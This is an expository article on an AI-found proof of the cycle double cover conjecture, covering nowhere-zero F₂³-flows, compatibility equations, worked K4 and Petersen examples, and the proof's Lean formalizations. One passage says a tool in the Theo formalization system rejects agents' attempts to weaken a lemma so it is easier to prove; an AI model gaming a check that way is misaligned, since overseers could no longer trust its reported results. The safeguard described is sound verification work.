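The theorem also holds for bridgeless graphs that are not 3-edge-connected. A counterexample with the fewest possible edges would be connected and would have two edges e and f whose removal disconnects it. Contracting e gives a smaller bridgeless graph, which has a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow. We can then restore e with the same label as f, and only need to check that the labels sum to 000 at the ends of e. When we add the sums at all the vertices on one side of the cut, each edge within that side counts twice and cancels, and the equal labels of e and f cancel each other, so the total is 000. Since the sum is 000 at every other vertex on that side, it must also be 000 at the end of e. Proofs that use the ring construction to get to cubic graphs need this more general version because the construction can produce graphs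 that two edges separate.

Kilpatrick stated the theorem for the integers modulo 8. Three even subgraphs can be turned into an integer flow by sending one unit around each cycle of the first, two around each cycle of the second and four around each cycle of the third. No edge carries more than 7 units, and the contributions to an edge can't cancel, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. This gives a nowhere-zero 8-flow without using Tutte's theorem.

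### Three different labels at every vertex

The labels x, y and z at a cubic vertex satisfy x + y + z = 000, so any two of them add up to the third. The three labels are also distinct, because two equal labels would cancel and make the third 000, which a nowhere-zero flow doesn't allow. Only seven sets of three nonzero labels meet these conditions. Kintali calls this the "local Fano-line rule", after the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points and seven lines of three points each.

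F₂³ is more useful here than the integers modulo 8, although both have eight elements and allow nowhere-zero flows on the same graphs. Modulo 8, two edges at a vertex can have the same label, as when three outgoing edges have the values 1, 1 and 6.

### Why six is not better than eight

In *Nowhere-zero 6-flows* (1981), Seymour improved the eight-flow theorem by proving that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero 6-flow. Tutte's conjecture that every such graph has a nowhere-zero 5-flow remains open. Kintali uses Seymour's theorem to obtain the labels. A nowhere-zero 6-flow is also a nowhere-zero 8-flow, and by Tutte's theorem, a graph with a nowhere-zero 8-flow also has a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow.

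OpenAI calls the 6-flow theorem "stronger, but unnecessary here", since the older 8-flow theorem already gives the required labels. Working with six elements directly would also complicate the argument. *A short proof of Seymour's 6-flow theorem* (DeVos and Nurse, 2025) uses labels that consist of a bit and a remainder modulo 3. The remainders 1 and 2 are negatives of each other, so the directions of the edges matter again. If every element of a finite group is its own negative, the size of the group is a power of two. Four elements are too few for snarks, so eight is the smallest size that works for every bridgeless graph.

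### Covering every edge, but not exactly twice

Two bits are enough for a graph that stays connected after the deletion of any three edges, because such a graph has two spanning trees with no edge in common, even without doubling its edges. The two corresponding even subgraphs, C₁ and C₂, together contain every edge. Their symmetric difference consists of the edges in exactly one of them, so adding it to C₁ and C₂ covers every edge exactly twice.

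Getting a double cover from three even subgraphs is harder. The subgraphs cover each edge one, two or three times, depending on the number of 1s in its label. If no edge has the label 111, adding the edges covered only once completes a double cover, as in Itai and Rodeh's version of the problem. In the K4 example, these edges form the triangle 123, which completes the double cover by the four triangular faces.

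This never works for a snark, because it would produce a double cover by four even subgraphs, which no snark has. So every nowhere-zero F₂³-flow on a snark has an edge labelled 111. The flow also uses the other six nonzero labels, because a change of coordinates can turn any of them into 111 while preserving all the sums. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger showed in 1983 that adding every possible symmetric difference of the three subgraphs gives a cover that contains each edge exactly four times, rather than twice.

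The Petersen graph, with the same numbering as before, has this nowhere-zero F₂³-flow:

| Label | Edges | Times covered |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0–1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0–5 | 1 |
| 100 | 2–7 | 1 |
| 011 | 0–4, 2–3, 6–8, 7–9 | 2 |
| 101 | 3–4, 5–8, 6–9 | 2 |
| 110 | 1–6, 3–8, 4–9 | 2 |
| 111 | 1–2, 5–7 | 3 |

The first position gives a cycle of length nine, 1-2-7-5-8-3-4-9-6-1. The second gives two cycles of length five, 1-2-3-8-6-1 and 0-5-7-9-4-0. The third gives the outer pentagon and the inner star. No double cover of the Petersen graph can contain both the pentagon and the star. Nor can it contain both cycles from the second position, since a symmetry of the graph takes them to the pentagon and the star. Any double cover built from this flow must therefore leave out at least two of the flow's three even subgraphs and use the labels in some other way.

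## How the proof turns a flow into pairs of labels

A nowhere-zero F₂³-flow gives every edge a three-bit string. OpenAI's proof replaces each edge's string with a pair of strings that add up to it, and uses the eight possible strings to name eight even subgraphs. For example, an edge with the pair {001, 100} belongs to the subgraphs named 001 and 100.

Hušek and Šámal start from the double cover, which shows why the proof uses pairs. Suppose a cubic graph has a double cover by at most eight even subgraphs. We name each subgraph with a different three-bit string and label each edge with the names of the two subgraphs that contain it. The two names on an edge are different, so their sum is not 000. At a vertex, each name appears on either none or two of the three edges, so the three edge sums add up to 000. The sums therefore form a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow. OpenAI's proof goes in the opposite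 direction, from a flow to pairs of names.

### From pairs to cycles

Lemma 2.1 of OpenAI's paper gives a sufficient condition for a cubic graph G without loops to have a cycle double cover. Each edge e gets a set P_e of two different elements of F₂³, and at every vertex, each of the eight elements must appear in the sets of either zero or two of the three edges.

To prove this, choose an element s and let M_s be the set of edges whose pair contains s. Every vertex meets zero or two edges of M_s, so each connected piece of M_s is a cycle. Of the eight sets, only M_s and M_s′ contain an edge with the pair {s, s′}. The edge is on one cycle from each, so the cycles from all eight sets cover it exactly twice.

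Kintali points out that a single label can trace several separate cycles and that some labels may not appear at all, so eight labels don't always give eight cycles. Oum proves the lemma for any graph without loops and any finite set of labels, requiring only that each label appear on an even number of edges at every vertex. In a cubic graph, that number must be zero or two.

A 3-edge-colouring is a special case. Red edges get the pair {000, 001}, blue edges {000, 010} and green edges {001, 010}. Each vertex has one edge of each colour, so each of the three strings appears there twice. The edges labelled 000 form the red-blue cycles, those labelled 001 the red-green cycles, and those labelled 010 the blue-green cycles. Together, these cycles are Szekeres's double cover.

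Three strings form only three different pairs, which are too few to label a snark. Eight strings form 28 pairs, which makes such a labelling possible. By Jaeger's theorem on small double covers, labelling a snark requires at least five of the eight strings.

### Eight choices at every vertex

Under the lemma's condition, any two of the three edges at a vertex share exactly one cycle, as in any double cover of a cubic graph, and so exactly one string. Their pairs must therefore be {p, q}, {q, r} and {p, r} for three different strings p, q and r. Kintali pictures the pairs as a triangle with the strings at its corners and the three edges as its sides.

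Now let the edges be a, b and c, with flow values x, y and z = x + y. The two strings on each edge should add up to its flow value. If t is the string that a and c have in common, the rest follows:

| Edge | Flow value | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| a | x | {t, t + x} |
| b | y | {t + x, t + z} |
| c | z | {t, t + z} |

The pair on b has the right sum because the two copies of t cancel and x + z = y. The strings t, t + x and t + z are all different because x and z are different and neither is 000. So there are exactly eight ways to label the edges at a vertex, one for each value of t. The string t is called the vertex shift because changing it adds the same string to every label at the vertex.

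All eight choices satisfy the lemma at that vertex, but every edge has two ends, and the choice at each end gives the edge a pair. Suppose an edge has the flow value 101. Four pairs have this sum: {000, 101}, {001, 100}, {010, 111} and {011, 110}. The choice at one end may give {011, 110} and the choice at the other {000, 101}. Since no two of the four pairs share a string, the pairs from the two ends are either identical or disjoint.

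This problem can be avoided in a 3-edge-coloured graph by giving all edges of the same colour the same flow value and taking the red edge as a, the green as b and the blue as c at every vertex. If every vertex has shift 000, the three proposed pairs are then the same at every vertex, so the two ends of each edge agree. In a snark, the shifts have to compensate for edges that have different places at their two ends. No choice of orders can prevent such differences, because places that matched on every edge would form a 3-edge-colouring, which a snark does not have.

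### The compatibility equations

OpenAI writes the condition for agreement as linear equations. All three pairs in the table can be put in the same form,

{t_v + g(v,e), t_v + g(v,e) + f(e)},

where t_v is the shift at the vertex v, f(e) is the flow value of the edge e, and g(v,e) is an "offset". The offset is 000 for the edges a and c and x for the edge b. For b, this gives t + x and t + x + y, which is t + z. The offset depends on both the vertex and the edge, so the same edge can have different offsets at its two ends.

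Let e join u and v, and write A = t_u + g(u,e) and B = t_v + g(v,e). The end at u gives the pair {A, A + f(e)}, and the end at v gives {B, B + f(e)}. These pairs are equal exactly when A = B or A = B + f(e), where the second case gives the same two strings in the opposite order. Equivalently, the pairs are equal exactly when A + B is 000 or f(e).

A bit ε_e can record which of these happens, with 0 for 000 and 1 for f(e). The condition is then A + B = ε_e f(e). Let d_e = g(u,e) + g(v,e) be the sum of the two offsets. Substituting the definitions of A and B and rearranging gives

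t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = d_e.

Each edge has one such compatibility equation. The flow and the orders at the vertices determine f(e) and d_e, so the only unknowns are the shifts and the bits. The equations are linear because no two unknowns are multiplied together. Each equation is between three-bit strings, so it is equivalent to three equations between single bits.

If some choice of shifts and bits solves all the equations, the two ends of every edge give the same pair. These pairs satisfy the condition in Lemma 2.1, so the graph has a cycle double cover. The rest of the proof only has to show that the equations always have a solution.

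### K4 from start to finish

K4 is small enough to solve by hand. The flow values in the table below add up to 000 at every vertex. At vertex 1, for example, 110 + 101 + 011 = 000. For the order a, b, c, take the edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 at vertex 1, then 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 at vertex 2, then 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 at vertex 3, and 1–4, 2–4, 3–4 at vertex 4. With all four shifts equal to 000, the vertices propose these pairs:

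| Edge | Flow value | Pair from the lower-numbered end | Pair from the higher-numbered end | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 110 | {000, 110} | {000, 110} | yes |
| 1–3 | 101 | {110, 011} | {000, 101} | no |
| 1–4 | 011 | {000, 011} | {000, 011} | yes |
| 2–3 | 100 | {110, 010} | {101, 001} | no |
| 2–4 | 010 | {000, 010} | {011, 001} | no |
| 3–4 | 001 | {000, 001} | {000, 001} | yes |

Only the middle edge b at each vertex has a nonzero offset. These offsets are 110 for edge 1–3 at vertex 1, 110 for edge 2–3 at vertex 2, 101 for edge 2–3 at vertex 3, and 011 for edge 2–4 at vertex 4. Adding the offsets at the two ends of each edge gives d_e. The compatibility equation then allows two values for the sum of the shifts, d_e if the bit is 0 and d_e + f(e) if it is 1:

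| Edge | d_e | Sum of the shifts at its ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 000 | 000 or 110 |
| 1–3 | 110 | 110 or 011 |
| 1–4 | 000 | 000 or 011 |
| 2–3 | 011 | 011 or 111 |
| 2–4 | 011 | 011 or 001 |
| 3–4 | 000 | 000 or 001 |

Adding the same string to all four shifts doesn't change any of these sums, so we can start with t₁ = 000. The edge 1–2 then requires t₂ to be 000 or 110, and 1–3 requires t₃ to be 110 or 011. Of the four combinations, only t₂ = 000 and t₃ = 011 have a sum that the edge 2–3 allows. The edge 1–4 requires t₄ to be 000 or 011, and 2–4 rules out 000, so t₄ = 011. This gives t₃ + t₄ = 000, which the remaining edge, 3–4, allows.

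The shifts 000, 000, 011, 011 therefore solve the system. Adding 010 to each gives another solution, 010, 010, 001, 001, whose labels are easier to read:

| Edge | ε_e | Pair from both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | {010, 100} |
| 1–3 | 1 | {001, 100} |
| 1–4 | 1 | {001, 010} |
| 2–3 | 0 | {000, 100} |
| 2–4 | 0 | {000, 010} |
| 3–4 | 0 | {000, 001} |

The string 000 is on the edges 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, which form the triangle 234. In the same way, the edges with 001 form the triangle 134, those with 010 form 124, and those with 100 form 123. The other four strings don't appear. These four triangles are the faces of the tetrahedron, and together they form a double cover.

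Of the 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to choose the four shifts, the calculation shows that exactly eight work. These eight choices all give the same four triangles under different names.

K4, chosen for its size, is an easy case because it is planar. Hušek and Šámal prove that the compatibility equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero flow on a planar cubic graph that stays connected when any one vertex is removed, even with more than three bits. In such a graph one can name the faces directly. In K4, the triangle 234 gets the name 000, and crossing an edge into another face adds that edge's flow value to the name. Crossing 3–4 gives 134 the name 001, crossing 2–4 gives 124 the name 010, and crossing 2–3 gives 123 the name 100. Each of the other three edges has a flow value equal to the sum of the names on its two sides, so the names are consistent. Writing the names of the two neighbouring faces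 on each edge gives the pairs in the table without solving any equations.

### Treating the three edges alike

In OpenAI's version, the edge b has a special role at every vertex. Geelen and Oum both rewrote the construction to remove it. In their versions, each edge gets the flow values of the other two edges at the vertex, with a shift s added to both:

- a gets {s + y, s + z}
- b gets {s + x, s + z}
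- c gets {s + x, s + y}

These are the same eight triangles as before, with s = t + y. The list of offsets is no longer needed. For an edge e between u and v, d_e is the sum of the flow value of either other edge at u and the flow value of either other edge at v. The choice doesn't matter, because the two other flow values at a vertex differ by f(e), and the bit ε_e accounts for the difference.

The unknowns also have a simpler meaning. The three strings at a vertex are s + x, s + y and s + z, which add up to s because x + y + z = 000. So the shift is the sum of the names of the three cycles that pass through the vertex, as Hušek and Šámal note. (Geelen calls the shifts "vertex potentials".)

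Two cycles pass along each edge e. At each end of e, they separate onto the other two edges there. The continuations at the two ends can be matched in two ways, and the bit ε_e records which one the cover uses. Hušek and Šámal show that, for a connected graph with fixed orders at the vertices, two solutions give the same cycles exactly when they have the same bits.

### The same method on the Petersen graph

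The Petersen graph is a better test because it is a snark and isn't planar, so there are no faces on a sphere to name. Take the flow in the last table of the previous section. In Geelen and Oum's version, these shifts solve the compatibility equations:

| Vertex | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 010 | 111 | 010 | 000 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 000 | 011 |

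For example, the other two edges at vertex 0 besides 0–1 have the flow values 010 and 011. Adding the shift 010 gives the pair {000, 001}. At vertex 1, the other two flow values are 111 and 110, and adding the shift 111 gives {000, 001} again. The remaining 14 edges work in the same way, and five strings appear in the pairs:

| String | Cycle it traces |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0-1-6-9-4-0 |
| 001 | 0-1-2-7-5-0 |
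| 011 | 0-4-3-8-5-0 |
| 101 | 2-3-8-6-9-7-2 |
| 110 | 1-2-3-4-9-7-5-8-6-1 |

These are the five cycles that covered the Petersen graph earlier. The flow's even subgraphs are combinations of these cycles. For example, the only names in the table that begin with a 1 are 101 and 110, so an edge's flow value begins with a 1 exactly when the edge lies on one of these two cycles but not both. Those edges form the nine-edge cycle that the flow's first bit defines.

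Of the 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways to choose the ten shifts, only 16 work for this flow. Eight of them give the cycles in the table, and the other eight give a different cover, whose cycles have lengths 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8.

The system has as many equations as unknowns, but that doesn't guarantee a solution. A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges. The shifts contribute 3n unknown bits and the edges another 3n/2, for a total of 9n/2. Each edge gives three bit equations, which also makes 9n/2. For the Petersen graph, both totals are 45. The system would have exactly one solution for any right-hand sides if the left-hand sides were independent, but they aren't, because adding the same string to every shift leaves them unchanged. Some of the left-hand sides must therefore add up to zero, and the system can be solved only if the corresponding right-hand sides always add up to zero too.

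## Why the labels can always be made to agree

Lemma 2.2 of OpenAI's paper states that the compatibility equations always have a solution. This requires that whenever some of the left-hand sides add up to zero, the corresponding right-hand sides do too, and the proof shows that they do.

### When bit equations have no solution

The equations p + q = 0, q + r = 0 and p + r = 1, where p, q and r are bits, have no solution. Each unknown occurs twice, and a bit added to itself is 0, so adding the three equations gives 0 = 1.

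Every unsolvable system of linear equations between bits contains a group of equations that add up to 0 = 1. Kintali proves this by elimination, picking an equation that contains some unknown p and adding it to every other equation that contains p. This removes p from the others. It doesn't change the solutions, because adding the same equation again undoes the step. Kintali then sets the chosen equation aside and repeats the process with the rest until they contain no unknowns.

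Each remaining equation is now either 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, and each is a sum of some of the original equations. If none is 0 = 1, we can solve the equations we set aside, starting with the last. Each one determines the unknown we used it to eliminate, and the other unknowns can all be 0.

OpenAI expresses the same fact in terms of dual vector spaces. Oum replaces these with a standard theorem about matrices to make the proof suitable for undergraduates.

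### Test vectors

The compatibility equation for an edge e between u and v is

t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = d_e,

where the shifts t_u and t_v and the bit ε_e are unknown. It stands for three bit equations, one for each position. To describe a group of bit equations, we give each edge a three-bit string h_e, its test vector, which has a 1 in the positions we want to include. For example, 101 selects the first and third equations, and 000 selects none.

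The dot product of two strings h and s is the bit h·s = h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + h₃s₃. It is 1 if the strings both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise, so 101·110 = 1 and 110·110 = 0. Strings with dot product 0 are called orthogonal. Adding up the selected bit equations for e gives

h_e·t_u + h_e·t_v + ε_e (h_e·f(e)) = h_e·d_e.

We now add these equations over all the edges. The unknowns on the left cancel exactly when the test vectors meet two conditions:

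1. On every edge, h_e·f(e) = 0. The bit ε_e occurs only in the equation for e, so nothing else can cancel it.
2. At every vertex, the three test vectors add up to 000. The shift t_v occurs in the equations for the three edges at v, which together contribute (h_a + h_b + h_c)·t_v. This is 0 for every possible t_v only if the sum in brackets is 000.

The compatibility equations therefore have a solution exactly when every family of test vectors that meets both conditions also satisfies

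Σ h_e·d_e = 0,

where the sum runs over all the edges. This is the duality criterion. It replaces the search for shifts with a claim about test vectors, in which the shifts no longer appear.

The second condition is that the test vectors form an F₂³-flow, which may take the value 000 on some edges. Hušek and Šámal call this flow an "annihilator flow" of f.

### A family of test vectors on K4

For the flow on K4 from the previous section, we can get a family of test vectors by swapping the first two bits of each flow value and replacing the third with 0, so x₁x₂x₃ becomes x₂x₁0. The dot product of the two strings is x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0, so the first condition holds. The second holds because the flow values at each vertex add up to 000, and swapping the first two bits and setting the third to 0 doesn't change that.

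The table writes p_v and q_v for the first and second bits of the shift t_v.

| Edge | Flow value | Test vector | Selected bit equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 110 | 110 | p₁ + p₂ + ε₁₂ = 0 and q₁ + q₂ + ε₁₂ = 0 |
| 1–3 | 101 | 010 | q₁ + q₃ = 1 |
| 1–4 | 011 | 100 | p₁ + p₄ = 0 |
| 2–3 | 100 | 010 | q₂ + q₃ = 1 |
| 2–4 | 010 | 100 | p₂ + p₄ = 0 |
| 3–4 | 001 | 000 | none |

Every unknown in the last column occurs exactly twice, so the left-hand sides add up to 0. Two of the right-hand sides are 1, so the right-hand sides also add up to 0. The sum is 0 = 0, and these six equations don't contradict each other.

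K4 has other families of test vectors. Hušek and Šámal showed by counting dimensions that a solvable system for a three-bit flow has exactly as many solutions as there are families of test vectors, because it has as many equations as unknowns. The flow on K4 therefore has eight families, including the one with 000 on every edge, and the flow on the Petersen graph has 16. One could check all of these by hand, but a proof for every cubic graph needs a general reason why the right-hand sides add up to 0.

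### The contribution of each vertex

Each d_e is the sum of two offsets, one from each end of the edge. So Σ h_e·d_e is a sum over the vertices, where each vertex v contributes the sum of h_e·g(v,e) over its three edges.

Let the edges at v be a, b and c, with flow values x, y and z. In OpenAI's version, the offsets of a and c are 000 and the offset of b is x. The whole contribution of v is therefore a single bit,

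λ = h_b·x.

To find out what this bit means, we can write down all nine dot products between the test vectors and the flow values at v:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_a | 0 | λ | λ |
| h_b | λ | 0 | λ |
| h_c | λ | λ | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal come from the first condition. Each row adds up to 0 because x + y + z = 000, and each column adds up to 0 because h_a + h_b + h_c = 000. The two off-diagonal entries in each row and each column are therefore equal. Together, these equalities make all six off-diagonal entries equal, as Oum shows. One of them is h_b·x, so all six are λ. It therefore doesn't matter which of the three edges we call b.

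The key step is the parity identity, in which λ is 1 if an odd number of the three test vectors at v are nonzero and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that λ = 1. Then every row of the table contains a 1. The string 000 has dot product 0 with everything, so all three test vectors are nonzero. The number of nonzero test vectors is therefore odd.

Now suppose that λ = 0. All three test vectors are then orthogonal to x, y and z. Half of the eight strings in F₂³ have dot product 0 with x, and half of those four also have dot product 0 with y, because y is neither 000 nor x. That leaves only 000 and one other string, n. Both are orthogonal to z, since z = x + y.

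Each of the three test vectors is therefore 000 or n. They add up to 000, so n occurs either never or twice, and the number of nonzero test vectors is even, as the identity requires.

Both cases occur in the K4 example:

| Vertex | Test vectors | Nonzero | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 010, 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 110, 010, 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 010, 010, 000 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 100, 100, 000 | 2 | 0 |

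At vertex 3, for instance, the flow values are 101, 100 and 001. The only nonzero string orthogonal to all three is 010.

### Counting every edge at both ends

By the parity identity, we can add up the contributions of all the vertices by counting the nonzero test vectors at each vertex. Every edge with a nonzero test vector has two ends, so the count includes it twice. The total is even, whatever the graph looks like:

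Σ h_e·d_e = Σ λ_v = 2 × (number of edges with h_e ≠ 000) = 0,

where the equalities hold modulo 2. In K4 the total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, twice the five edges with nonzero test vectors.

So no group of compatibility equations adds up to 0 = 1, which means the system has a solution. This completes the proof for cubic graphs, and the standard reduction extends it to all bridgeless graphs. The argument doesn't give the shifts explicitly, but one can compute them for any particular graph by elimination.

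The Petersen graph has a family in which λ is 0 everywhere. This family has 111 on the five edges of the cycle 3-4-9-6-8-3 and 000 on the other ten edges. The flow values along the cycle are 101, 110, 101, 011 and 110. Each has two 1s, so its dot product with 111 is 0. Every vertex on the cycle has two nonzero test vectors and every other vertex has none, so the total is again ten.

Hušek and Šámal finish the proof with a slightly different count. They keep only the edges with nonzero test vectors. Three edges then remain at each vertex with λ = 1, and two or none remain at every other vertex. Any graph has an even number of vertices with an odd number of edges, so λ is 1 at an even number of vertices.

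Geelen instead looks at the edges between vertices with λ = 0 and vertices with λ = 1. In his version, which treats the three edges at a vertex alike, an edge contributes λ_u + λ_v to the sum, so only these edges contribute a 1. They all have nonzero test vectors. Every vertex with λ = 0 has an even number of edges with nonzero test vectors, so the number of edges between the two groups is even.

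### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The argument about the table of dot products uses the assumption that the graph is cubic. With three edges at a vertex, each row has a zero on the diagonal and two other entries, which must be equal because the row adds up to 0. With four edges, each row would have three entries off the diagonal, and these could add up to 0 without all being equal, so a single bit λ would no longer describe the vertex.

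This calculation does not require the graph to be bridgeless. Kintali notes that the compatibility equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero F₂³-flow on a loopless cubic graph, connected or not. The proof needs bridgelessness only earlier, when it uses the eight-flow theorem to obtain the flow. Oum assumes that no two edges separate the graph, also only to obtain the flow.

The flow must be nowhere-zero for the parity identity to hold. If z were 000, then x and y would be equal, so any string orthogonal to x would be orthogonal to all the flow values at the vertex. There would be three such nonzero strings instead of one. These three strings add up to 000, so they could all be test vectors at a vertex where λ = 0, in which case the number of nonzero test vectors would be odd.

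### Why the argument stops at three bits

Longer strings cause the same problem even when the flow is nowhere-zero. With four bits there are 16 strings. Half of them are orthogonal to x, and half of those are also orthogonal to y, which leaves 0000 and three others. For example, if the flow values at a vertex are 0100, 1000 and 1100, the strings 0011, 0001 and 0010 are orthogonal to all of them. These three add up to 0000, so they can serve as the test vectors with λ = 0. But the number of nonzero vectors is then odd.

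This can make the whole system unsolvable. Hušek and Šámal give a construction that uses the graph K₃,₃, in which each of the vertices 1, 2 and 3 is joined to each of 4, 5 and 6. One flow of this kind, with test vectors that meet both conditions, is:

| Edge | Flow value | Test vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0100 | 0011 |
| 1–5 | 1000 | 0001 |
| 1–6 | 1100 | 0010 |
| 2–4 | 1011 | 0011 |
| 2–5 | 1110 | 0001 |
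| 2–6 | 0101 | 0010 |
| 3–4 | 1111 | 0000 |
| 3–5 | 0110 | 0000 |
| 3–6 | 1001 | 0000 |

Vertices 1 and 2 have the same three test vectors, all nonzero, but different flow values. At vertex 2, the dot product of 0011 (on edge 2–4) with 1110 (the flow value on edge 2–5) is 1, so λ = 1, which agrees with the parity identity. At vertex 1, all the dot products are 0, so λ = 0 and the identity fails. The other four vertices each have two nonzero test vectors or none, and λ = 0 at each.

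The number of nonzero test vectors, counted at both ends, is 12, which is still even. But the contributions sum to 1, so the parities no longer match. The selected equations add up to 0 = 1, so no choice of shifts works for this flow. The same construction gives unsolvable flows on every bridgeless cubic graph that is not planar, although snarks need five bits instead of four.

With three bits there are as many equations as unknowns, but with four bits a cubic graph with n vertices has n/2 more equations than unknowns. The extra equations create many more families of test vectors, any of which could show that the system is inconsistent.

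The argument is even easier with two bits, because only 00 is orthogonal to all the flow values at a vertex, so λ = 0 forces all three test vectors to be 00. But a cubic graph has a nowhere-zero two-bit flow only if it is 3-edge-colourable, and such graphs were already known to have double covers. Every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero three-bit flow, and three bits are still few enough for the parity identity to hold.

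The failure with four bits depends on the flow as well as the graph. In the K₃,₃ example, the first two bits of the flow values form a nowhere-zero flow, which is a 3-edge-colouring. Replacing the last two bits with 00 on every edge therefore gives a four-bit flow whose compatibility equations have a solution.

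## How the proof was checked

Several mathematicians rewrote the proof in their own terms within weeks of the announcement, and at least four groups have formalized all or part of it in Lean. Lean can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to judge whether the theorem as stated in Lean is the cycle double cover conjecture.

### Mathematicians who rewrote the proof

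Jim Geelen, a graph theorist at the University of Waterloo, dated his two-page retelling 20 July 2026, ten days after the announcement. He wrote it to clarify the proof for himself and says that it offers no new insights. Besides treating the three edges at a vertex alike, he replaced OpenAI's dual vector spaces with a proof by contradiction, which assumes that some of the equations add up to 0 = 1. He checks only the new part of the argument, citing Jaeger for the flow and calling the reduction to cubic graphs well known and easy. He already calls the result the "Cycle Double Cover Theorem".

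An exposition by Sang-il Oum, of the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, covers more. Its 4 August version proves both steps that OpenAI took from the literature, the reduction to cubic graphs and the existence of the flow. Oum assumes only Fleischner's splitting lemma and the theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams on edge-disjoint spanning trees. He also states the duality criterion for any field and for strings of length two or more, which shows that the criterion is ordinary linear algebra. Oum discloses using GPT-5.6 for parts of the revision, so his text is not entirely independent of the model that found the proof.

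Oum's rewrite of the proof introduced a small mistake. It states his criterion for all graphs, including those with loops, but the criterion fails for a graph with one vertex and one loop. The vertex shift occurs twice in the loop's equation and cancels, so the equation may have no solution. Yet the test vectors at the vertex must add up to 000, which forces the loop's test vector to be 000, so the criterion wrongly implies that a solution exists. This doesn't affect the theorem, because Oum applies the criterion only to cubic graphs that stay connected when any two edges are removed. Such graphs have no loops, since the only other edge at a cubic vertex with a loop is a bridge. Lean would have rejected any proof of the criterion that didn't assume the graph was loopless.

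Johannes Carmesin wrote "Yes, the proof is correct" in a guest post on the Matroid Union blog in July. He then listed the retellings by Geelen and Oum, a talk by Oum and three Lean formalizations, one of which he had worked on.

Hušek and Šámal tested the argument by rederiving its main steps in the language of graphs drawn on surfaces and then proving a converse. The converse is that every double cover of a cubic graph by eight even subgraphs (some possibly empty), labeled by the eight strings, comes from exactly one flow and one solution of the compatibility equations.

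We can check this on K4 by counting both sides. K4 has only two double covers: the four triangles and the three four-edge cycles. Any two triangles share an edge, so they need different names, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to name them. The four-edge cycles also need different names, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways, for a total of 2,016.

K4 also has 210 nowhere-zero F₂³-flows. For the 42 that use only three different values, the equations have 16 solutions each. For the other 168, they have 8 each. The total is again 42 × 16 + 168 × 8 = 2,016.

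### The Lean formalizations

To formalize a theorem in Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement and a proof, and a small core program checks every step. The author can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete. Lean can also list every axiom on which a theorem depends.

OpenAI published its formalization in a code repository, cdc-lean, dated the day before the announcement. Some early coverage missed it. Eden AI's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* described the proof as a possible "stepping stone to a formally verified version", although OpenAI already had one. Adam Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour* included the repository in its reading list but still discussed what the result would mean "if it holds".

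Carmesin names two formalizations besides OpenAI's and calls all three independent. Krystal Guo formalized the core argument, and Vaibhav Bajpai, Utku Okur and Carmesin produced another version. Carmesin doesn't mention whether anyone outside OpenAI has rerun Lean on the company's files, but this matters less because there are two other formalizations.

Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe another formalization in much more detail in *Beyond the Library*. Their system, Theo, uses Claude models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic to translate research papers into Lean. One instance of the model coordinates others that write definitions, break the proof into lemmas and prove them. For the cycle double cover paper, Theo produced 5,713 lines of Lean without a "sorry". The run took 45.7 hours, far longer than the search for the proof. It would have cost about $438 at list prices,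 the least of the seven papers they formalized.

Theo's instructions for research papers were to follow the paper's proof rather than invent another. Its formalization therefore checks OpenAI's argument as well as the truth of the theorem. To stop agents from weakening a lemma to make it easier to prove, a separate tool rejects any attempt that changes the statement being proved.

While formalizing a paper by Pham from the 2025 Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference, Theo also found a false lemma that human reviewers had missed, and gave a counterexample on a set of 13 elements. This leaves a gap in the published proof, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that Pham's theorem may still be true. They report no such gap in OpenAI's paper.

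### Theorems taken from elsewhere

Theo doesn't have to prove every result that a paper cites. It can enter a published theorem as an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. For the cycle double cover paper, Theo first traced the two cited steps back to older results. Its final version has three axioms besides Lean's standard ones:

- Fleischner's splitting lemma
- the spanning-tree theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams
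- Oswald Veblen's theorem of 1912 that every even subgraph splits into cycles with no edge in common

The first two are the theorems Oum assumes, and the third has a short, elementary proof. All three are much older than OpenAI's proof, and Lean has checked everything the model added to them.

The written versions and Theo's formalization start from different results:

| Version | Reduction to cubic graphs | Existence of the flow |
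|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | cites Jaeger | cites Kilpatrick and Jaeger |
| Geelen | calls it well known | cites Jaeger |
| Oum | proves it from Fleischner's lemma | proves it from the spanning-tree theorem |
| Kintali | proves it with the ring construction | cites Seymour's 6-flow theorem and Tutte's theorem on groups |
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | prove it from Fleischner's lemma | prove it from the spanning-tree theorem |

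Oum and Kintali assume entirely different theorems. If Fleischner's lemma were flawed, Kintali's version would be unaffected. But it is less useful as a separate check of the new part, because it solves the same compatibility equations with the same offsets as OpenAI's paper. Kintali also developed it with OpenAI's Codex over several rounds of prompting and checking.

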